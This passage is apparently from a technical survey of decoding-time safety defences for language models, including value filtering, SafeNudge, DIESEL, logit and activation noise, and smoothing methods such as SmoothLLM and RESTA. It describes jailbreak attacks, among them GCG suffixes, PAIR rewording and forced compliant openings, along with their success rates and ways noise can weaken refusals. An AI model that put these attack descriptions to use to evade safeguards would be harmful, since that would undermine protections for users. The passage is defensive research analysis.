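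Here $V_t$ is the value after token $t$. Among answers that end safely, $S_t$ starts at 1, and its expected next value always equals its current one. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with these properties reaches a level $L$ with a probability of at most $1/L$. For $p = 0.9$, a value of 0.5 corresponds to $S_t = 9$, so the bound is 1/9, or 11.1% again.

The mean in the bound is simpler than it looks. Prompts with a high $p$ contribute more safe answers, and with that weighting the mean works out as the overall share of unsafe answers divided by the overall share of safe ones. An operator therefore needs only one number about the base model to calculate the limit:

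| Base answers that are safe | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 60% | 28.6% | 66.7% | No limit |

On ordinary traffic, even a strict threshold alters few safe answers overall, but it can still affect one group of users heavily. For example, questions about poisons or lock-picking may have a $p$ of 0.6, and the filter could alter most of the safe answers to them.

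### Calibrating a learned estimate

The bound assumes exact values, which nobody can calculate for real text. Einbinder and colleagues instead train a probe, a small network that estimates the value after each token from the model's activations. In their tests, the probe's estimates differed from the actual frequency of safe endings by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer.

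An estimate with such errors no longer behaves like a fair game, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. If a probe reads 0.2 too low, a threshold of 0.3 triggers the filter at a true value of 0.5, which raises the limit from 4.8% to 11.1% when $p$ is 0.9. Random errors can also trigger the filter, since one low reading anywhere in a long answer is enough.

Calibration restores a guarantee by measuring how often the actual probe gives false alarms. The operator generates answers to held-out prompts with the base model, keeps the safe ones, and records the lowest estimate each receives. The operator then sets the threshold as high as possible while keeping the rate of unnecessary interventions at or below a chosen level, $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in SafeDecoding). With $n$ safe answers, at most $\lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor - 1$ of them may have a lowest estimate below the threshold.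 For 860 safe answers and a target of 5%, the limit is 42.

This procedure, an application of conformal risk control, works with any probe. With an inaccurate probe, it sets a lower threshold and gives less safety for the same number of disturbed answers. The guarantee requires new prompts to be statistically similar to the held-out ones, so an operator who calibrates on office questions can't rely on it when the service opens to teenagers. It also holds only on average over calibration sets and future answers, so it may not hold for a particular kind of question.

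### What value filtering achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B), using prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). They compared it with four baselines: ordinary decoding, ARGS, and two methods that sample from the Gibbs form (controlled decoding and CARDS).

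On HH-RLHF, where 84% of the base model's answers were harmless, the filter gave these results:

| Target rate α | Answers left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target, so the calibration worked. But the gentlest setting did not improve safety, and the result on BeaverTails was the same (86.5% harmless, against 86% without the filter). At that setting, the filter still changed 17% of the HH-RLHF answers, and safe answers can account for only about 4 percentage points of that. It must therefore have changed roughly three quarters of the unsafe answers. Most of these stayed unsafe, probably because a low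 threshold accepts replacement tokens that are themselves unlikely to lead to a safe ending.

Raising harmlessness from 84% to 93.5% meant allowing the filter to change up to 45% of the safe answers. These changes didn't necessarily make the answers worse. The share of helpful answers fell by five points between the targets of 0.05 and 0.45, and each share has a standard error of 3.5 points. The helpfulness judge also counted obeying a harmful request as helpful, so some of the drop comes from the filter preventing harmful answers, as intended.

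On HH-RLHF prompts with a safe base answer, ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS all made the answers less safe, less helpful and less similar to the original, while the filter showed no significant loss. On prompts with an unsafe base answer, the filter performed about as well as its competitors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it stayed closer to the base model but had no advantage in the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

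The comparison on safe answers probably overstates the filter's advantage. The filter keeps the base model's sampled token whenever that token passes, so many of its answers are identical to the originals. The competing methods sample new tokens, and they changed every answer. Sampling the unaltered model a second time would also change the wording and turn some safe answers unsafe. A second sample from that model would have shown how much of the competitors' loss came from steering and how much from resampling.

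The researchers also added random noise to the value estimates, and the filter remained safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran controlled decoding at $\lambda = 0.2$, which can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%. That is close to no intervention, so the result is weak evidence about how the filter would compare with a stronger Gibbs method.

Changing a safe answer can even make it harmful. In one example, the base model's answer to a request for petrol bomb instructions is a refusal with suggestions for safe hobbies. The filtered answer begins with almost the same refusal, but continues with "That said" and the start of a description of the device. Three of the paper's six examples become harmful in this way. The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that an unnecessary intervention can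 reduce safety as well as quality.

The fallback rate was below 10% at every setting except the highest target on HH-RLHF, where it reached 68%. The researchers advise against that setting.

The probe is the most demanding requirement, since training it took 5,000 prompts with 16 to 24 answers each, all labelled by a judge model. The judge's labels matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). However, under its instructions, any answer containing an explicit slur counts as unsafe, even one that quotes the slur to condemn it. A probe trained on those labels can make the same mistakes as a word list, including damaging the quotation for the history teacher. Calibration can't correct this because it uses the same labels as ground truth.

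### After a detector fires

A detector only has to judge the text already written, so it doesn't need a value for every candidate token. CARE's guard model works this way and triggers a rollback. *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents a lighter version, SafeNudge, which deletes almost nothing. Its detector is a small classifier that uses the model's last-layer activations and starts checking after the fifth token.

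When the detector's score exceeds a threshold, SafeNudge replaces the latest token with a hidden message that the model was about to write something unsafe and will now correct it. It then repeats the last few visible tokens after the message, so that the sentence continues smoothly for the user. It does this at most once per answer. SafeNudge never edits the logits, but like logit suppression, it has to decide when to intervene.

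The researchers simulated successful jailbreaks by forcing each answer to 260 harmful requests to open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is a". They also built a token ban with the same detector, which removes any leading candidate that would push the score over the threshold. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results:

| Measure | Unaltered | Token ban | SafeNudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 55.4% | 45.4% | 25.0% |
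| Perplexity on harmful requests | 5.4 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| Perplexity on benign prompts | 10.5 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| IFEval score | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Time per token, relative to unaltered | 1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

SafeNudge cut the rate of unsafe answers by more than half, or 30.4 percentage points. On a version of the model without safety training, it cut the rate only from 82.7% to 72.3%. SafeNudge's hidden message apparently relies on the model's existing tendency to refuse.

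Einbinder and colleagues didn't test value filtering against jailbreaks, but their results with the token ban suggest that it could damage the text. Once a forced opening has given harmful continuations nearly all the probability, removing them leaves only poor tokens, and perplexity almost quadruples. The ban was the researchers' own adaptation of an older method, so a better-trained filter might do less damage.

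Fonseca and colleagues describe the effect on fluency as negligible, which is more accurate for harmful requests than for benign ones, where perplexity rose by 38%. They put the loss on IFEval at about 5%, which is the average of a six-point fall for this model and a four-point fall for the version without safety training. Relative to the original scores, the falls are about 10% and 7%. Only 1.5% of the answers to benign prompts were unsafe to begin with, so there was very little safety to gain.

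False alarms are a likely cause. On held-out texts, the detector was 92% accurate, caught 97% of the unsafe texts, and was correct in 88% of its alarms, which implies that it flagged roughly one safe text in eight. At that rate, a service whose answers were 1% unsafe would get about 13 false alarms for each correct one. Real traffic may trigger fewer, because the held-out texts may include harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, as some of the harmless training examples did. It could also trigger more, because the other harmless training examples were answers to IFEval prompts, the same kind that the benign test used.

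The threshold gives some control over this. Scores for normal answers mostly stayed at or below 0.2, while the detector flagged most jailbroken answers at thresholds up to 0.8. Fonseca and colleagues suggest a threshold between these values. Jailbroken answers usually crossed the threshold within the first 5 to 20 tokens, which is too late for a method that stops after two tokens.

### Stopping the answer

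If every available continuation looks unsafe, a program can also give up. Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2025), in *DIESEL*, combine this option with a reranking of tokens at every step. The operator describes unwanted topics in plain words, such as "violence and violent crimes". For each of the five most probable tokens, a small embedding model compares the answer so far, including that token, with every description. The token's safety score $\gamma_i$ is 1 minus the highest similarity, and the program picks the token with the largest

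$$p_i + 15\,d\,\gamma_i$$

where $d$ is the difference between the highest and lowest safety scores among the five.

The factor $d$ makes the reranking selective. The safest candidate gains $15d^2$ over the least safe one, which can overturn a probability lead of less than 4 points when $d$ is 0.05 and a lead of 60 points when $d$ is 0.2. If the best safety score is below 0.6, the program abandons the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

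DIESEL cut the success rate of an attack that adapts to the model from 93% to 22% on Llama 3, and a typical answer took 1.34 times as long. Scores on three short-answer benchmarks barely changed, but judged quality on Just-Eval fell by 4.8 to 8.3%, depending on the model. This loss was larger than SafeDecoding's on the same benchmark, although the two papers used different models.

Ganon and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can discard an answer that could have continued safely. The similarity score makes this more likely, because advice for victims of violence may resemble the description "violence and violent crimes" about as closely as a threat does. Reranking might make the advice clumsier, but stopping replaces all of it with a refusal, even if the text so far was good.

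## Adding noise while the model writes

Noise injection uses random numbers, so it doesn't need the list, classifier or second model that logit suppression uses to choose its targets. But those numbers are unrelated to the text's meaning. A program can add noise to the logits, where it affects only the choice of the next token, or to the activations, where it affects the computation that produces the logits.

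### Sampling already adds noise

A program can make Gumbel noise, a particular kind of random number, by drawing $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computing $-\ln(-\ln u)$. Suppose it draws a fresh Gumbel number $G_i$ for every token, multiplies it by $T$, adds it to the token's logit and picks the highest total. Then

$$\Pr(\text{token } i \text{ has the highest } z_i + T G_i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

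The right-hand side is the softmax at temperature $T$, so this procedure is the same as sampling at that temperature. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a proof for $T = 1$. Dividing every total by $T$ doesn't change which is highest, so the result holds for other temperatures.

The reason is easier to see if each token has an alarm clock that rings at a random time. The quantity $e^{-(z_i/T + G_i)}$ behaves like the wait until token $i$'s clock rings, with an average rate of $e^{z_i/T}$. The token with the highest total has the shortest wait, and the chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

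According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), modern samplers use this trick internally because it avoids sorting the tokens and suits graphics processors. A chat model that samples its answers may therefore already have Gumbel noise on its logits. In the four-token example, the program writes "her" 23.7% of the time with noise of scale 1 and 27.6% with noise of scale 2, the same as sampling at temperatures 1 and 2.

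More noise makes the text more varied, but it also makes refusals less certain. If "Sorry" has a probability of 80% and "Sure" has 20%, a model using greedy decoding always refuses. Gumbel noise of scale 1 makes the model start with "Sure" 20% of the time, and scale 2 raises this to 33%. If a jailbreak prompt has swapped the two probabilities, the same noise brings back some refusals. But safety-trained models already refuse most plainly harmful requests, so on those requests noise can remove more refusals than it can add.

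Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. At temperature 2, the models still gave a coherent refusal on 91.9% of the prompts they refused under greedy decoding. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

The results are less clear at lower temperatures. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through four models at temperatures from 0 to 1, and the verdict changed between runs for 18 to 28% of them. Some of this was measurement error, because the verdict changed for 5 to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0. The share of requests that the models fully obeyed was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent.

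Howard and colleagues also propose a fix for services that want varied text. The program starts a greedy answer. If the answer begins like a refusal, the program finishes and returns it. Otherwise, the program discards the draft and samples an answer at the high temperature. This method preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals and added 2.2 to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. It can't help when a jailbreak makes the greedy answer itself harmful.

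### Gaussian noise on the logits

Researchers more often add Gaussian noise, whose strength is its standard deviation, $\sigma$. Suppose the top token's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's, and the program adds independent noise to both before picking the higher one. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the program picks the runner-up with probability $\Phi(-2/(\sigma\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

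| Noise σ | Chance of a swap | Swaps in 200 tokens | Temperature with the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 16 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 24% | 48 | 1.73 |

The third column assumes a gap of 2 at every step, but real gaps vary widely. Reducing the noise from 1 to 0.5 cuts the swaps from about 16 per answer to about one in every two answers. The last column shows that, for this gap, noise of 1 with greedy decoding is milder than ordinary sampling at temperature 1.

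If the program samples after adding the noise, and one token holds nearly all the probability, the noise multiplies a rare alternative's probability by $e^{d}$, where $d$ is the difference between their noise values. The average of this factor is $e^{\sigma^2}$, which is 2.7 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.3 at $\sigma = 0.5$. At $\sigma = 1$, an alternative with a probability of 0.1% rises to about 0.27% on average. The probability rises even though the noise averages zero, because a $d$ of +1 multiplies it by 2.72, while a $d$ of −1 only cuts it to 0.37 of its value. The same factor applies to a harmful token when the model is about to refuse and to a refusal token when it is about to comply.

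The losses can build up over a long text. *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that zero-mean logit noise tends to lower the probability of a correct continuation wherever the model is not certain. In one case, the noise lowers this probability by an estimated 18% per step (a factor of about $e^{-0.2}$), so ten such steps would leave 14% of the original probability. The noise makes most long texts less likely and a few random ones much more likely.

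Noise can also push an irrelevant token to the top, because there are so many of them. *Top-nσ* (2024) warns that text quality can suffer when the gap narrows between their logits and those of the few plausible candidates. If 50,000 irrelevant tokens each have a logit 15 below the top one, noise with $\sigma = 2$ gives one of them the highest logit about once in 1,000 steps. At $\sigma = 3$, this happens in 23% of steps, which would make the text unreadable. A program can avoid this by discarding improbable tokens before it adds the noise. Discarding them afterwards is too late, since the noise may already have put a nonsense token on top.

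### Digits and connecting words

Some tokens tolerate noise much better than others. In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) added noise to the logits of several reasoning models to imitate the rounding errors from compressing a model to 4-bit numbers. They sorted the models' predictions by entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Low-entropy tokens, where the model is confident, were mostly digits and operators, while high-entropy tokens were often connecting phrases.

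The researchers then added noise to either the quarter of predictions with the lowest entropy, where the model was most confident, or the quarter with the highest. Accuracy on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, fell sharply with noise on the confident tokens and much less with noise on the uncertain ones. In their examples, noise on uncertain tokens changed the wording but left the solution intact, while a wrong digit or operator spoiled every later step that depended on it.

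This noise was proportional to each logit, so a logit of 20 received ten times as much as a logit of 2. Noise of a fixed size would rarely overturn a confident choice. Strengths of proportional noise are hard to compare between models, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the size of the noise but leaves the softmax unchanged. The result is still a warning for ordinary answers, where a sentence can remain correct if the noise changes a connecting word but becomes wrong if it changes a dose.

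### Noise against copying

Logit noise does have a plausible safety use in preventing a model from copying private documents. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. An attacker asks the model to repeat everything it was given. To counter this, the paper's method, PAD, adds very little Gaussian noise when the model is confident and more when it is not.

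Noise can disrupt verbatim copying because a single changed token makes the copy inexact. If noise changes 2% of tokens, a 50-token passage stays intact only 36% of the time, whereas an answer in the model's own words may lose little. On a set of medical conversations, PAD cut the number of prompts that produced verbatim text by 52% with Pythia-6.9B and by 29% with Llama2-7B. Uniform noise did nearly as well (49% and 27%), so adapting the noise contributed little. The percentages are safer to use than the raw counts, some of which exceed the 250 prompts the researchers say they ran.

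The effect on quality is much less certain. As the researchers increased the noise on Llama2-7B, perplexity fell from 11.25 to 8.23 and then rose to 10.50. They suggest it fell because the copied fragments were awkward and moderate noise replaced them with smoother prose. These figures come from attack prompts, so they don't measure the quality of answers to ordinary questions. At the two strictest privacy settings, nothing leaked but the output was unusable.

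Wang and colleagues found that raising the noise factor from 1 to 5 cut verbatim leaks by 31%, and raising it from 5 to 10 cut the remaining leaks by more than half. They recommend moderate noise and say that going further brings only modest gains in privacy, but these figures suggest the gains are larger.

### Noise inside the network

Logit noise affects the answer only if it changes which token the program picks. Activation noise can affect the answer even when the picked token stays the same, because later layers work on the disturbed values and the model reuses some of those layers' results when it writes later tokens. Activation noise can therefore change the meaning of an answer as well as its wording.

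The effect of noise is also uneven. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually shifted a model's activations from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed over long stretches, then changed sharply with a small further step. The boundaries between these stretches seemed to correspond to differences in meaning. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also found that models are more sensitive to disturbances in some directions than in others. A harmless result at one noise level is therefore weak evidence that a slightly higher level is safe.

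Shahani and Scheutz found a similar drop in mathematics. They gave 15 AIME problems to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the answers of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without noise, the model solved 4 problems, made arithmetic errors on 1 and failed to finish 10. At each of the three lowest noise levels, it solved an average of between 3.2 and 4.2 problems over five runs. The average was 1.8 at the next level, and 0.8 and 1.4 at the two highest.

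At low noise the model's score held steady, but its finished answers became less reliable. It finished more problems than before, apparently because the noise broke some of the loops in which it kept correcting itself. However, the share of finished answers that were correct fell from 80% to between 52% and 66%. This is a rough estimate because there were only 15 problems, but a user who sees a finished answer cares more about that share than about the overall score.

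The solutions mostly kept their overall structure, and the errors were often local slips in calculation. A fluency score would have rated some polished answers with wrong arithmetic above messier ones in which the model corrected itself and reached the right result. The noise also seemed to make the model check its work more. To test this, the researchers planted errors in the prompts. The model corrected about 83% of them with low noise and with none, which suggests that the noise had only given it more errors to notice.

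Extra training didn't protect a model's skills either. Shahani and Scheutz fine-tuned several versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems, using different amounts of training. Under strong noise, all the versions scored similarly. Random noise also weakened refusals in most of the open models they tested, so an operator who adds activation noise for any purpose should test refusals again.

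### Five models write children's stories

Noise can be added to make text more varied. Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, used it to vary short Arabic stories for early reading tests, where children may answer from memory if the plots are repetitive. The stories had to follow rules such as staying within 60 words, using the present tense and containing exactly one proper name.

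The researchers compared four ways of adding Gaussian noise:

- to the embedding of each new token;
- to the output of the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens;
- to the same attention output, but with more noise when the model's attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens (the adaptive version);
- to the residual stream, the running set of values that each block of the network adds to, after a block has finished its work.

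The researchers scaled the noise to the typical size of each model's activations and added none to the prompt. The non-adaptive methods used less noise as the story went on, to make the ending cleaner. For comparison, the researchers also sampled at temperature 1.8 with top-k (k = 40) or top-p (p = 0.9). Each of five small models wrote 50 stories with each method. The table shows the percentage of stories that collapsed into repetition or nonsense.

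| Method | ALLaM 7B | AceGPT 8B | Fanar 9B | Jais 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.8, top-k | 0 | 84 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Temperature 1.8, top-p | 4 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Noise on embeddings | 22 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 100 |
| Noise on attention | 28 | 0 | 34 | 4 | 44 |
| Noise on attention, adaptive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise on residual stream | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

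The same relative amount of embedding noise did not visibly raise AceGPT's collapse rate but ruined every story from Phi-4-mini. The researchers suspect that Phi-4-mini, a general multilingual model, was too weak in Arabic to tolerate noise at the very first stage of processing.

Residual-stream noise caused no collapses. The next table compares it with high temperature and top-k. The unaltered model's score comes before each arrow. Diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct stories in the set, so 50 identical stories would score 1. GPT-5.3 judged each story's quality (out of 10) and the school grade it would suit, where the target was grades 1 to 3.

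| Model | Diversity, residual noise | Quality, residual noise | Quality, temperature 1.8 | Grade, residual noise | Grade, temperature 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 7.14 → 8.42 | 7.23 → 7.30 | 7.23 → 4.89 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 6 |
| AceGPT 8B | 9.95 → 10.23 | 5.78 → 5.11 | 5.78 → 0.42 | 4 → 4 | – |
| Fanar 9B | 8.47 → 8.61 | 7.97 → 8.33 | 7.97 → 4.32 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| Jais 8B | 4.71 → 7.09 | 8.08 → 6.97 | 8.08 → 8.18 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
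| Phi-4-mini | 10.45 → 11.64 | 4.64 → 3.67 | 4.64 → 2.59 | 4 → 5 | – |

High temperature raised the reading level of ALLaM's and Fanar's stories, probably because it made rarer and more adult words more likely. In the four models built for Arabic, residual noise varied the stories without raising their reading level. Fanar's high-temperature stories also scored as harder on a readability formula, but ALLaM's top-p stories scored as easier than the originals.

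Khalid and colleagues conclude that residual noise and adaptive attention noise consistently improve diversity without a substantial loss of quality. The evidence for residual noise is good on ALLaM but weaker on the other models. On Jais, it brought the largest gain in diversity but also a statistically significant fall in quality. The gains on Fanar and AceGPT were small and may be due to chance, since the significance tests didn't cover diversity. Adaptive attention noise lowered the diversity of Fanar's stories to 8.10 and their quality to 6.39. On ALLaM, it left diversity almost unchanged at 7.19. The non-adaptive version raised ALLaM's diversity to 9.51, but quality fell to 2.55, so much of that variety was broken text.

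The comparison with temperature also needs caution, because 1.8 is an extreme setting and the researchers didn't try a milder one. Even so, on Jais a temperature of 1.8 kept quality at 8.18 while raising diversity to 6.37, which many users would prefer to the residual-noise result. The researchers also report that the models largely kept following the story rules under residual noise, but the unaltered models already broke about three of the seven rules per story. Human teachers haven't checked the ratings.

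### Variety without random disturbance

Varying the plan of a text can work better than making its token choices more random. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), raising the temperature of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1.5 on writing prompts slightly lowered diversity compared with asking directly, from 5.31 to 4.74, and lowered quality from 8.21 to 7.91. Giving the model different keywords raised diversity to 6.93 and quality to 8.40. With GPT-5-mini, different outlines raised diversity from 4.96 to 8.71 with no loss of quality. Scores varied a lot between prompts, so the small drop in diversity at high temperature may not be real, but the gain from outlines is large.

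A model can also learn to use random noise to choose between plans. *PRISM* (2026) adds Gaussian noise only to the embeddings of special tokens, which leaves the words of the request intact. During training, the same question appears with different noise and different valid answers, so the model learns to use the noise to choose among them. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) avoids this training by appending random embeddings to the prompt and leaving the existing ones unchanged.

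## Using noise to defend against adversarial prompts

Random noise inside the network disturbs good and bad answers alike. Noise in the prompt can be more selective, because jailbreak prompts are often fragile. An attacker usually has to try many versions before one works, and a small change to that version can make it fail again, while an ordinary request often still works with a few misspellings.

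Smoothing relies on noise disrupting attacks more than it disrupts harmless prompts. It makes several noisy copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and takes a vote. If the noise breaks the attack in most copies, the user gets a refusal. Most copies of a harmless prompt should still lead to an ordinary answer.

### What the vote adds

Suppose the noise breaks the attack in any one copy with probability $a$. If the program makes $N$ copies and blocks the attack when at least half of them break, then

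$$\Pr(\text{blocked}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, this gives:

| One copy breaks the attack | The vote blocks the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 83% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 20% | 3% |

The vote makes noise almost certain to work when it usually works anyway, but less effective when it usually fails. If the noise breaks an attack 20% of the time, a single noisy copy blocks one attempt in five, while ten copies and a vote block about one in 30.

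### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM (2023) applied smoothing to jailbreak defence. The GCG attack appends a tuned string of gibberish to a prompt, and Robey and colleagues found that changing 10% of the characters in that suffix could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and alters each at random, by inserting characters, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a continuous stretch. The model answers every copy, and a judge function marks each reply as a successful jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns a random reply from the majority group.

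The user therefore always gets a reply to a damaged prompt. "How do I kill a frozen program?" has 31 characters, so a 10% setting replaces three. The vote doesn't help the program pick a good reply, because the judge only checks for harm. A useful answer, a confused answer and a needless refusal all count as harmless, and the program may return any of them.

Robey and colleagues also prove a guarantee for $k$-unstable attacks, which fail if at least $k$ characters of the suffix change and succeed otherwise. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes 20 characters, about ten of them in the suffix. If $k$ is 5, the noise breaks the attack in nearly every copy of the prompt. If $k$ is 12, the noise breaks it in roughly a quarter of the copies, and the vote across copies blocks the attack less than 10% of the time. *Towards Realistic Guarantees*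 argues that real attacks rarely have such a sharp threshold, and replaces it with a probabilistic condition based on measured attack success rates.

### RESTA

Hase and colleagues moved the noise from the characters to the embeddings. Their method, RESTA, works as follows:

1. The program makes ten copies of the prompt's embeddings and adds separate random noise to the user's text in each. It leaves the operator's instructions alone.
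2. The model proposes its most likely next token for each copy.
3. The most common proposal becomes the next token of the answer, and the program adds it, without noise, to every copy.
4. After 20 tokens, the program drops the noisy copies. The model continues from the original prompt and the 20 tokens it has written.

Voting on tokens removes the need for a judge and greatly reduces computation. For a 500-token answer, SmoothLLM with ten copies generates 5,000 tokens, while RESTA generates 680. But votes for refusing can be split between different tokens. If four copies produce "Sure", three produce "Sorry" and three produce "I" (as in "I can't help"), "Sure" wins although six of the ten were starting a refusal.

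These are the results on Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model, with GCG prompts. The number after RESTA is the strength of the noise.

| Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 61.5 | 47 |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8 | 24 |
| RESTA, 0.8 | 9% | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| RESTA, 1.0 | 2% | 50.3 | 27.5 |

SmoothLLM cut the AlpacaEval win rate by more than half and the IFEval score by almost half. Robey and colleagues, who used four other benchmarks, had described the loss of ordinary performance as "small, though non-negligible".

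At a strength of 0.8, RESTA lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by only 3.8 points, which could be due to chance with 805 prompts. But it lowered the IFEval score by a third, which is far too much for chance, probably because an early mistake can't be undone. If the instruction is to use only lowercase letters and the noisy opening starts with a capital, the answer fails however well it continues. A judge model comparing two whole answers may overlook the capital. An operator who tested only with AlpacaEval would therefore conclude that this setting hardly affected quality.

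Hase and colleagues also tried character noise with RESTA's token vote and 20-token limit. This combination scored 31.4 on IFEval, the same as RESTA at 0.8, but 44% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 9% against RESTA. So much of RESTA's advantage comes from the embedding noise itself, not just from the shorter intervention.

The strengths in the table apply only to noise that lengthens or shortens each embedding without changing its direction. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes every number in the embedding independently, and the attack went from almost full success to none as its strength rose from 0.01 to 0.04. A Vicuna-13B embedding has 5,120 numbers, so these small changes add up to a total shift of roughly 0.7 to 2.9. A strength copied from one kind of noise to the other could therefore have no effect or destroy the text.

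### Fluent attacks and newer models

GCG is the easiest attack for noise to defeat, but other defences can stop it without changing the model's answers. In Hase and colleagues' tests, a filter that rejected prompts with unusually high perplexity caught every GCG prompt and rejected less than 1% of the benign ones. The filter did little to stop fluent attacks, so those attacks are a better test of whether noise is worth the harm it does to the text.

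The PAIR attack, in which another model rewords a request until the target model complies, succeeded 84% of the time on undefended Vicuna-13B and 66% against SmoothLLM. RESTA at a noise level of 1.0 reduced the success rate to 30%, with the same loss of quality as in the table. At 0.4, the AlpacaEval and IFEval scores stayed close to the original (60.5 and 44.4), but half of the attacks succeeded.

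RESTA may also miss answers that turn harmful later, because after 20 tokens the model generates from the original jailbreak prompt without noise. Hase and colleagues limited the answers in their attack tests to 150 tokens, so they couldn't detect harm that started after that.

Vicuna and Llama 2, the other model in these tests, date from 2023. In *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models. On average, the attacks succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 17 to 24% of the time against o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *SoK* describes a wide gap between models from before 2025 and later ones. Age doesn't fully explain the differences, however, since the average was 62% against Qwen3-235B, which was released in 2025. Results on Vicuna are therefore weak evidence of how much noise would improve the safety of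 a particular current model.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM on six newer open-weight models, using a collection of 100 jailbreak prompts written in fluent language, such as role-play scenarios. Four models refused every prompt without any defence, so SmoothLLM could not make them safer. The average attack success rate across all six models was 13.3% without SmoothLLM and 15.2% with it.

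That increase is 11 answers out of 600, which could be due to chance. On one model, Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38%. That rise is harder to attribute to chance, but it was the largest of 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The safest conclusion is that SmoothLLM gave no measurable protection, rather than that it made the models less safe.

Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that fluent jailbreaks still work with a few wrong letters. The noise leaves the attack intact in nearly every copy, so the vote largely reproduces what the model would have done without the noise. They did not test benign prompts, so their audit provides no evidence about the loss of quality.

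### Using noise only to test the prompt

A defense can use noise only to decide whether to answer, so that the model never writes its answer from a noisy prompt. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add noise to the embeddings of a few tokens and check whether the model now refuses. They repeat this with different noise, up to a set number of attempts, and reject the prompt as a jailbreak if the model refuses on any of them. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt without noise.

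This method depends on a jailbreak prompt being a disguised version of a request that the model already refuses. Disturbing the disguise should bring the refusal back, whereas a benign prompt has no refusal behind it. The rates below are percentages:

| Prompts | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, detected | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| PAIR, detected | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Random search, detected | 88 | 100 | 98 |
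| I-FSJ (a few examples in the prompt), detected | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (combined strategies), detected | 65 | 68 | 52 |
| AlpacaEval, false alarms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IFEval, false alarms | 0 | 2 | 0 |

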